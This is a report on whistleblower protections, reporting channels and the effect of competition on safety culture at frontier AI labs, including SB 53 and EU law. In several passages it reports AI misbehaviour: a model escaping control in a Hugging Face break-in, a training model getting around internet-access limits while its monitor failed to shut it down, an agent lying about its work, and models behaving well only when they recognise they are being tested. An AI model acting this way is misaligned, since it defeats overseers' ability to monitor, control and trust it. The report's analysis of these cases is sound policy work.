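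The rules should also protect people who quickly report their own mistakes. If Wang's account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her over an accident she reported within minutes and a permission she had already asked it to remove. US aviation regulators waive penalties for many honest mistakes that pilots report within ten days. A lab that punishes people who promptly report such mistakes teaches its staff to say nothing. But OpenAI alleges repeated violations by all three, so Wang's account may leave something out.

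### Written reasons and independent review

Korbak says the company gave him its reason for dismissing him in conversation, without details, and put nothing in writing. A written reason would at least have put the accusation on record. It could name the rule, the date and the kind of information involved without repeating the secret itself. The dismissed person could then answer it, show it to a lawyer or publish it.

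Companies have reasons to avoid this, since a written accusation can become evidence in a lawsuit, and publishing one about a named person could harm someone innocent. These are stronger reasons against publishing the accusation than against telling the person concerned. The company could tell everyone else what the violation was and which rule it broke, without naming anyone. In a case as well known as this one, colleagues would guess who was meant, but they would also learn what the rule forbids.

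Staff also need a reason to believe the explanation. A reviewer who does not report to the managers involved could read the messages and the policy, interview both sides, and check whether others had done the same thing without being punished. At OpenAI the natural choice is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which already has the three researchers' letter. Some staff may not trust a company committee, so it could appoint an outside lawyer with security clearance from both sides.

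A lab that believes someone is leaking secrets can cut off that person's access the same afternoon, but delay any dismissal and keep paying them until a reviewer outside the dispute has looked at the evidence. This addresses the main objection to requiring a review first, which is that the lab cannot leave a suspected leaker's access open for a month while the reviewer works.

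## Reporting channels and legal protection

An employee whose manager dismisses a concern can raise it with someone else in the company, report it to a public authority or go to the press. That choice determines who looks into the concern and whether the law protects the employee.

Ruth, a hypothetical employee of a large lab in San Francisco, tests whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. In its published safety framework, the lab promises to run such a test before every release. Two days before a launch, Ruth finds that her team has skipped the test. Her manager tells her the previous model passed, the computers are busy and the launch will go ahead.

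### Routes past a manager

Ruth could go to a compliance officer, who checks that the company follows the law and its own rules but may know too little biology to judge what the missing test means. She could use an anonymous form, though in a small team her manager may still guess who sent it. At some labs she could report to a board member, who has authority over the executives but depends on them for most information about the company.

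The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, cites this advice in its assessment *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It also cites research which found that people who had reported internally brought over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show that internal reports are riskier, because most people report internally first. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter within their organisation.

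A reporting channel is of little use if the person named in a complaint can choose the investigator or edit the findings. The employee who complained needs to hear the result by a set deadline, because an answer after the launch comes too late. Contractors and former employees also need access to the channel, since they may know about the same faults.

### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) separates misconduct, such as breaking the law or a company rule, from "AI Safety Concerns", meaning any good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm.

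OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. After some cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has punished them.

When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team consults experts on the subject. The team can pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and the company sets no deadline for completing it.

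If Ruth worked at OpenAI, her report could fit either procedure. The company lists intentional violations of its rules on AI testing as misconduct, and failure to comply with its *Preparedness Framework* as a safety concern. The deadlines apply to misconduct reports, so she would have the best chance of getting them if she accused her manager of deliberately breaking a rule. A colleague who reported only a vague worry, like the expert testers' unease about the GPT-4o update, would get no deadline.

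The safety review also has a narrow purpose, to check whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. Compliance staff can conclude that the concern is about a business decision the appropriate people have already made. If the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring had used this procedure, a reviewer could have found that the executives had the authority and the information, and closed the case without asking whether the decision was right.

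OpenAI has a reason for this limit, since compliance staff are badly placed to overrule researchers on a technical question and people can disagree about safety in good faith. An appeal to the board's committee would let people with more authority review the decision itself, but AIWI found no right of appeal in the policy.

### How the companies' published terms compare

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, gives staff a choice of who receives a report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no similar rule for a report about the chief executive, who approves the company's risk assessments jointly with the officer.

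The anonymous channel is for violations of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so when Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, it also changed what staff could report as a violation. In the same month it updated its separate policy on reporting violations. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the update added channels and a way to ask informally whether something might break the rules, which would suit an employee who is not yet sure enough to accuse anyone. For other safety matters, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting improvements.

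Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 covers the subject briefly and lets employees report concerns about AI governance through the company's ordinary channels, anonymously if they wish.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (*Responsible Scaling Policy*) | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Microsoft (2025 framework) |
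|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Misconduct and AI safety | Violations of this policy | Not public | AI governance |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Not public | Yes |
| Who reads them | Compliance team, with experts | A choice of recipients | Not public | Ordinary company channels |
| Reports about senior people | Conflict check for misconduct; no separate route | A board member, if about the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not public | Not stated |
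| Deadline | 2 and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety | "Promptly" | Not public | Not stated |
| Feedback to the person | Yes, as far as privacy and law allow | None promised; the board gets quarterly updates | Not public | Not stated |
| Contractors | Yes, but some must tell their own employer first | Not mentioned | Not public | Not stated |
| Former staff | Only under the EU terms | No reporting right stated, but no contract may stop them from raising safety concerns | Not public | Not stated |

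OpenAI's policy covers more people and subjects, but Anthropic's is clearer about what happens when a report concerns the official in charge. Anthropic also commits to investigating every report of a violation, while OpenAI can treat a similar report as a safety concern and only review it.

### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI launched a campaign on 30 July 2025 asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies (Whistleblowing International Network, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*, 2025). More than 35 organisations and scholars have signed the call. On the campaign's main page, *AI Companies*, AIWI asks first for the policy itself and second for evidence that it works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many people left the company after making one.

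OpenAI was the first to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic followed in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic's policy as partial because it covers only the company's safety framework. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations it had sent the company.

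The campaign's influence is hard to separate from other causes. OpenAI told AIWI that it started the revision before it received the recommendations, and a California law that requires internal channels took effect the same month. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

None of the six companies on the campaign's list publishes results. Publishing them is fairly common elsewhere. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Such numbers are ambiguous, as they are in aviation. A 2020 study from George Washington University examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies and found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Reporting may help prevent trouble,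 or well-run companies may receive more reports.

AIWI has also interviewed current and former staff of frontier labs, many of whom did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using it. Another said managers would automatically learn if an employee took part in training on internal whistleblowing. People who talk to a whistleblower charity probably trust their employers less than most staff do, so these interviews cannot show how common such fears are.

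### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its employee provisions are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code.

SB 53's main whistleblower protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is still unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. A biosecurity tester almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the computers that run the tests might not.

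A lab may not punish a covered employee for a report, or prevent one by contract or policy, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- The lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The lab has violated SB 53's rules on transparency.

The section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also limits who may receive the report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

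*Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the risk by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law covers the risk as well as the harm, so an employee need not wait for an incident before reporting.

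A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly summaries of reports and responses to officers and directors. SB 53 excludes an officer or director from these summaries if the report accuses that person of wrongdoing. Employers must also tell staff about their rights. AIWI noted that OpenAI does not promise the monthly updates or quarterly summaries in its policy, although it may provide them in practice.

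An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for a temporary order during the case, and recover reasonable attorney's fees after winning. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. This rule would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, where the company gave reasons other than the employees' safety work.

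An older law, Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, protects employees outside the covered group. It prohibits retaliation against any California employee who reports a violation of the law to a government agency or within the company (Institute for Law & AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). It does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

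### When SB 53 would protect Ruth

Suppose Ruth writes to the head of safety about the skipped test, and the lab dismisses her a month later. SB 53 should protect her because her job is to assess catastrophic risks and she reported the problem to someone with authority over her work. The law also makes large developers liable if they fail to follow their own published frameworks, so she has good reason to believe that the lab broke the law and does not have to show that the model was dangerous.

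Small changes to the facts weaken or remove that protection:

| Change | Protection under SB 53 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The framework does not promise the test | Only if she has reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic danger | Skipping a voluntary test is not in itself a violation |
| She works in billing and saw the decision by chance | Probably none, though section 1102.5 could help | Her job does not involve these risks |
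| She is a contractor | None | The law covers employees |
| She tells only a friend on her team | None | The friend has no authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| She tells a newspaper or an outside evaluator such as METR | None | Neither is a permitted recipient |
| The test was for flattery, and the framework does not promise it | Almost certainly none | Many separate harmful conversations are not a single catastrophic incident |

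In the first change, the framework contains no promise to run the test, so Ruth needs evidence of danger, which the test itself might have supplied. If an early trial showed the model correctly explaining how to make a pathogen more infectious, she has a good case. If she knows only that nobody ran the test, the lab can argue that she had no reasonable cause to believe the model was dangerous. A lab could also reduce its legal exposure by promising fewer tests.

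According to the official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous reporting channel, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere hunch can therefore file an anonymous report and be left unprotected if a manager works out who sent it. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that the good-faith standard should apply throughout, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

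Critics attacked the law's narrow coverage soon after it passed. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had reduced the number of people it protects. The Tech Policy Press article *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* praised the internal reporting channel and the duty to inform staff, but warned that the limits on which employees and harms are covered could discourage people from reporting reasonable concerns.

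According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies raised the opposite objection, lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections because the laws could expose trade secrets. SB 53 largely avoids this risk by keeping protected reports within the company and the government. Anthropic endorsed the law in September 2025. OpenAI opposed it, but after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

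### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the version that lawmakers passed in 2025 did not protect whistleblowers. The state's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger does not have to threaten 50 lives. If Ruth worked in New York, she could rely on the general law even if the skipped test was voluntary or she was a contractor.

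Illinois's SB 315 requires published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, but it is less clear whether it gives staff any rights of their own. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects employees who report a violation of the law or, since January 2025, a substantial and specific danger to the public.

### Protection in the European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. The act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, so skipping such an evaluation could count as a breach.

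The directive protects more people than SB 53. OpenAI's EU terms list former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, among others. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A person can also report directly to a public authority.

SB 53 never protects people who go to the press, but the directive does in limited circumstances. These include cases where the person reported the breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, or where the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. If Ruth worked in Dublin and the launch was two days away, she might meet the second condition, but she would have to convince a court that the danger was real and urgent. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it does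 little for employees in California, where much of the frontier work takes place.

According to a passage quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI counts telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year as a sign of a healthy risk culture, and suggests publishing the policy online.

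### The federal bill

No US federal law specifically protects employees who warn about dangerous AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still considering in early December.

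The bill would protect people who tell Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers about a violation of the law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration. The defence amendment would also cover contractors.

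*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to show a gap in whistleblower protection. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the escape and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them, because most private-sector whistleblower laws cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Under SB 53, the employee would have had to expect a violation or a very large catastrophe. The break-in did not cause such a catastrophe, but a warning might still have qualified if it reasonably predicted something worse.

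Koch, who founded AIWI, had a further reason to want enforceable rights after the October dismissals. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-writers said that under voluntary rules, an AI company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

### Use of these laws so far

No court is known to have ruled on SB 53's employee provisions. The nearest case is a suit in California state court by a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank. He says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* adds that the concerns included discriminatory bias. Bias would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so the state's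 older employment laws may be more useful for that part of his claim.

In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The case concerns harm to the public, so it will not directly test whether an employee can safely report such signs.

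Reports that never reach a court are harder to count. From 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

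## Why competition makes these practices hard to keep

The law can protect an employee who reports a skipped safety test, but it doesn't give the team time to run the test. Time, staff and computing power are scarce at every frontier lab, and competition affects how leaders divide them.

### How a race affects daily work

Staff often experience competition as an earlier launch date. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman called having such a rival "invigorating" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward.

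A fixed launch date can shorten testing without anyone deciding to test less. Suppose a lab plans six weeks of training, three weeks of tests and one week to fix what the testers find. If training overruns by two weeks and the launch date stays, only two weeks remain for tests and fixes instead of four. The testers will probably drop the slowest tests, such as long tasks in which an agent works alone. They then find fewer faults, which makes the launch look safer.

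Launches also take up safety staff's time. Each new model needs tests, a system card and a case for the leaders who approve it, which leaves the people who do this work less time to design better tests. A team that spends eight weeks on every launch has 20 weeks a year for other work if there are four launches, but only four weeks if there are six. OpenAI released or planned a new flagship model in each of September, October and November 2026.

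Staff who own shares also gain when the company grows. If a delay lowers the share price by 2%, an employee with $3 million in shares loses $60,000, while the harm the delay might prevent is uncertain and would fall mostly on strangers. Nobody has measured how much this incentive affects judgement inside labs. Some people resist it, including Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any shares there had vested.

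Finally, leaders may believe that a less careful rival gains from any delay. Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100. They split it equally if they work at the same speed, but if only one hurries, it gets 70 and the careful lab gets 30. Each lab that hurries also adds a 5% chance of an accident that costs both labs 200, because customers and governments turn against the whole industry. That is an average loss of 10 to each lab for every lab that hurries. The table shows what one lab can expect to earn:

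| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| This lab is careful | 50 | 20 |
| This lab hurries | 60 | 30 |

Each lab earns 10 more by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and earn 30 each. Each would earn 50 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The example leaves out harm to everyone else, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell stressed when he called the race to build human-level AI "a race towards the edge of a cliff".

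A lab that considers itself the most careful can also argue for speed on the grounds that dangerous AI is coming anyway and the careful lab should build it first. Rival labs can all believe they are the most careful. The argument is also hard to test unless the lab says in advance what it will do with its lead. Anthropic's November 2026 training delay is one case of a lab giving up part of a lead for safety work.

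### Jan Leike's resignation

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week in May 2024.

Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered Leike's reasons for leaving OpenAI in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Leike had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Leike also complained that Leike's team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

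OpenAI then broke up the team of about 20 and merged it into other teams, according to one of its members (Aaronson, in *Openness on OpenAI*). A reasonable argument for this is that safety researchers can learn a lot by working next to the engineers who train the models. But they may then report to managers with launch dates to meet, and no team leader is left to ask for the promised computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune in August that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized". OpenAI dissolved a second team, AGI Readiness, that autumn when its head, Miles Brundage, left. That team had studied how prepared the company and the world were for such AI.

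Leike's account shows that safety research lost out to products, but it does not show that fear of rivals was the reason. OpenAI has also refused computing power to people trying to make models more capable. Jerry Tworek, who led its work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, according to Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Research that will not improve the next product may struggle in such a company, and that includes much safety research.

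Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, made a similar complaint when he resigned in February 2026. His letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma gave no example, so the letter is weak evidence about any particular decision.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

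David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October 2026, and The Express Tribune summarised it in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He granted that OpenAI had thrived on this method. But it guarantees occasional failures, and he wrote that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). If a failure could be irreversible, companies have to get things nearly right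 the first time. Robinson cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September and sees a real risk of such a failure in the very near future.

The Hugging Face break-in is Robinson's main example. Its immediate consequences were limited, but Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Robinson also pointed to a later failure. OpenAI reported that after it had tightened its safeguards, a model in training got around the limits on internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down as designed. Staff took two and a half hours to stop the run by hand, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. OpenAI's August plan had set a 30-minute limit for responding to the most serious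 alerts.

Robinson proposed that AI companies work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He also proposed developing a better science of alignment before building much more capable models, since a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

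Robinson thought the debate should cover the culture inside companies as well as particular laws, but he did not expect companies to change that culture on their own. He and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes, and he concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the companies.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He listed improvements to security, training, monitoring and work with outside evaluators. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, which gives some support to the claim about holding models back. But most of the listed improvements strengthen safeguards after they have failed, which is the method Robinson criticised.

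Some readers online suspected that Robinson spoke up only after he had made enough money in AI, and one on X suggested that people who write such essays should disclose their shareholdings. Disclosure would be useful, but it would not affect his argument about irreversible failures. His account of the pace of work is more open to doubt because it describes what one person saw. However, executives put the release schedule first when they replied to the two employees who had warned about monitoring, which is consistent with his account.

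### Why nuclear and aviation practice may not transfer

David Manheim, who researches risk and AI policy, wrote in 2023 that several features of AI make a safety culture hard to build. AI researchers disagree about what the dangers are, whereas people in a safety culture usually agree. People also take more care over dangers they regularly face, but most serious AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Existing safety cultures rely on routines, such as checklists and drills, that suit familiar hazards. AI companies inherited their habits from universities, where few researchers expect their work to cause harm, and from startups, which value speed.

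Manheim explained why the work is difficult but still recommended audits, red-teaming and methods for identifying future risks. He warned that companies that do not care about safety turn such measures into box-ticking. One of his points is now weaker, because loss of control over AI agents is no longer only a future risk. But the harm from the Hugging Face break-in still fell on people at another company.

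Raymond Arnold, who helps run an online forum about AI, made a related argument in 2023 about one common plan for safe development. The lab uses each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and stops if it cannot show that the next one is safe to run. Arnold asked whether an organisation could carry out this plan, leaving aside whether it is technically possible. He argued that the lab would have to be willing to stop indefinitely, and that everyone with power there, including senior engineers, would have to treat being ready to stop as a main part of the job.

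It is hard for a lab to stay ready to pause its work. Careful procedures are annoying, so staff who doubt the danger find ways around them. The signs that it is time to stop are subtle, and people are slow to notice facts that would wreck their plans. During a pause, a manager has to find other work for hundreds of people who may fear for their jobs, and researchers who disagree can leave for a lab that has not paused. Arnold concluded that this readiness has to be among a lab's top three priorities, because anything lower gives way when schedules get tight.

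Building such a culture also takes a long time. Some hospitals set out in 2007 to copy the reliability of nuclear aircraft carriers and were still reporting on their progress 12 years later.

AI labs differ from nuclear operators and airlines in more than culture. Airlines have decades of records on the same kinds of aircraft, while a lab replaces its main product every few months, which makes old evidence less useful. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in n independent runs can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, that limit is about 0.1%. When a new model replaces the old one, the tester can't assume the same limit applies and has to start counting again.

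A US company cannot run a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so it cannot get ahead of its rivals by skipping the safety review. Airlines compete fiercely on price, but none may cut fares by flying uncertified aircraft. Frontier AI labs in the United States need no such licence, so a lab that copies the nuclear industry's slow reviews loses time to rivals that do not.

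### What a lab can still borrow

These differences are a good reason not to copy another industry's checklists. They matter less for layered safeguards, planning and learning from incidents, because those practices help even when nobody can predict every failure.

If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, only 0.1% of such actions get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). This works even if the lab cannot predict each action, as long as the safeguards fail for different reasons. If one dangerous action in 50 exploits a weakness that all three share, at least 2% get through, 20 times as many. Shared weaknesses are a bigger problem in AI than in a reactor because a capable agent, unlike a faulty pump, may look for a way around the next safeguard. A lab that uses one AI model to monitor another also has to check that the two do not share blind spots.

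Planning helps because it lets leaders make decisions when the pressure is lower. Before training starts, they can settle which results would stop the project, who would stop it and what staff would do meanwhile. This partly addresses Arnold's worry about idle teams, though leaders can still abandon the plan when a rival launches.

An industry can start learning from incidents before it has a long record of them. The US set up its national aviation reporting system after one crash that a shared warning might have prevented. AI labs now have plenty of near misses to learn from, but competition gives them a reason to keep the details private.

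Chip design may be a closer comparison than nuclear power, because chip companies, like AI labs, make a new and complicated product every time. They often give verification, the search for design errors, to a separate team that can be larger than the design team. But a serious error can ruin a chip company, which gives it a strong reason to pay for verification, while the harm from a faulty AI model may fall mostly on people outside the lab.

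### Forces in the other direction

Liability could give a lab the same reason to be careful that the chip company has. In the two-lab example, a lab would no longer benefit from hurrying if it had to pay more than 200 for causing an accident, on top of its other losses, because a 5% chance of that bill outweighs the gain of 10. There is little evidence yet that lawsuits change how labs test their models. California's case against OpenAI over the break-in began only in November 2026. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives the weakest incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

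Failures are expensive even when they don't lead to a court case. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said searching 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents was costing more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, a year of searching would cost over $180 million. That cost gives OpenAI's leaders a commercial reason to prevent another such failure, but it is small compared with what a lab might hope to gain from being first.

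Regulation can slow all competing labs at once, which no single company can do. It has already changed what labs publish. OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. There is less evidence that regulation has lengthened testing, and California's SB 53 mostly holds companies to frameworks they wrote themselves. Around the time Robinson resigned, AI executives signed a pledge with President Donald Trump to add safety controls, but it was not binding, so a company could break it and gain an advantage over rivals that complied. Badly designed rules can also backfire. Arnold heard from biologists that some laboratory safety rules are so strict that staff see them as a way for the institution to avoid blame and stop taking them seriously.

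Customer demand can support safety practices or work against them. A business will not want an agent that lies about its work, so the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra were both commercial and safety problems. But trial users liked the GPT-4o update that flattered them, and a powerful customer may object to limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper oversight. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to Briefly's *'This was about principle, not people'*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned in March (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). She objected that OpenAI had rushed the announcement "without the guardrails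 defined", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Head of Robotics Resigns*.

Recruitment offers the clearest examples of how competition might reward care, because skilled researchers are scarce and can change labs. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on model policy, made the same move in January 2026. If a reputation for care attracts such people, a lab has a commercial reason to earn one. But a few well-known moves do not show how many researchers choose an employer for its safety record, and pay, colleagues and computing power also matter to them. Each departure also leaves the less careful lab with fewer people who would object to its launch dates.

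## How to tell whether a safety culture works

Researchers who want to join the most careful lab have to judge labs from the outside, as do customers and regulators. They can misjudge which lab is most careful if they rely only on an obvious figure, the number of problems each lab's staff report.

### Why counting reports misleads

Suppose lab A has 40 faults in a year and its staff report 75% of them, while lab B has 100 faults and its staff report 20%. Lab A then has 30 reports and lab B has 20. Anyone who treats the number of reports as the number of faults will think lab B is safer, although it has 80 unreported faults and lab A has 10.

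The count can also mislead over time. If lab B reduces its faults to 80 and persuades staff to report half of them, its reports double from 20 to 40, even though it has improved in both respects. A board that paid executives a bonus for fewer reports would deny them the bonus that year.

Amy Edmondson came across this problem in a 1996 hospital study that preceded her better-known paper on psychological safety. She expected units with better leadership to have fewer drug errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the study, investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight randomly selected units at two teaching hospitals. They checked patients' charts and visited the units every day, and took confidential reports from staff. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

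Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the hospital units, and the better-led units tended to have more. The correlation between a unit's rate of detected errors and its staff's rating of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the units identically.

Other results suggest that the well-led units were more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates. The correlation with coaching was also strong (0.79) for errors known only from voluntary reports, but it was 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that investigators also found in the charts. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the stricter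 units who felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making a mistake.

The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson acknowledged that it could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. It shows that a low error count is poor evidence of safety, but because of these limits it does not show that open units are safer.

A lab can learn more by finding errors in two ways, as the hospital investigators did, than by only counting reports. It can search its own records for faults and check how many of them staff had already reported. Suppose such a search finds a random half of the faults at each of two labs. At lab A it finds 20, and staff had reported 15 of them, or 75%. At lab B it finds 50, and staff had reported 10, or 20%. Dividing each lab's total reports by its reporting rate gives the true number of faults, which is 30 / 0.75 = 40 at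 lab A and 20 / 0.20 = 100 at lab B.

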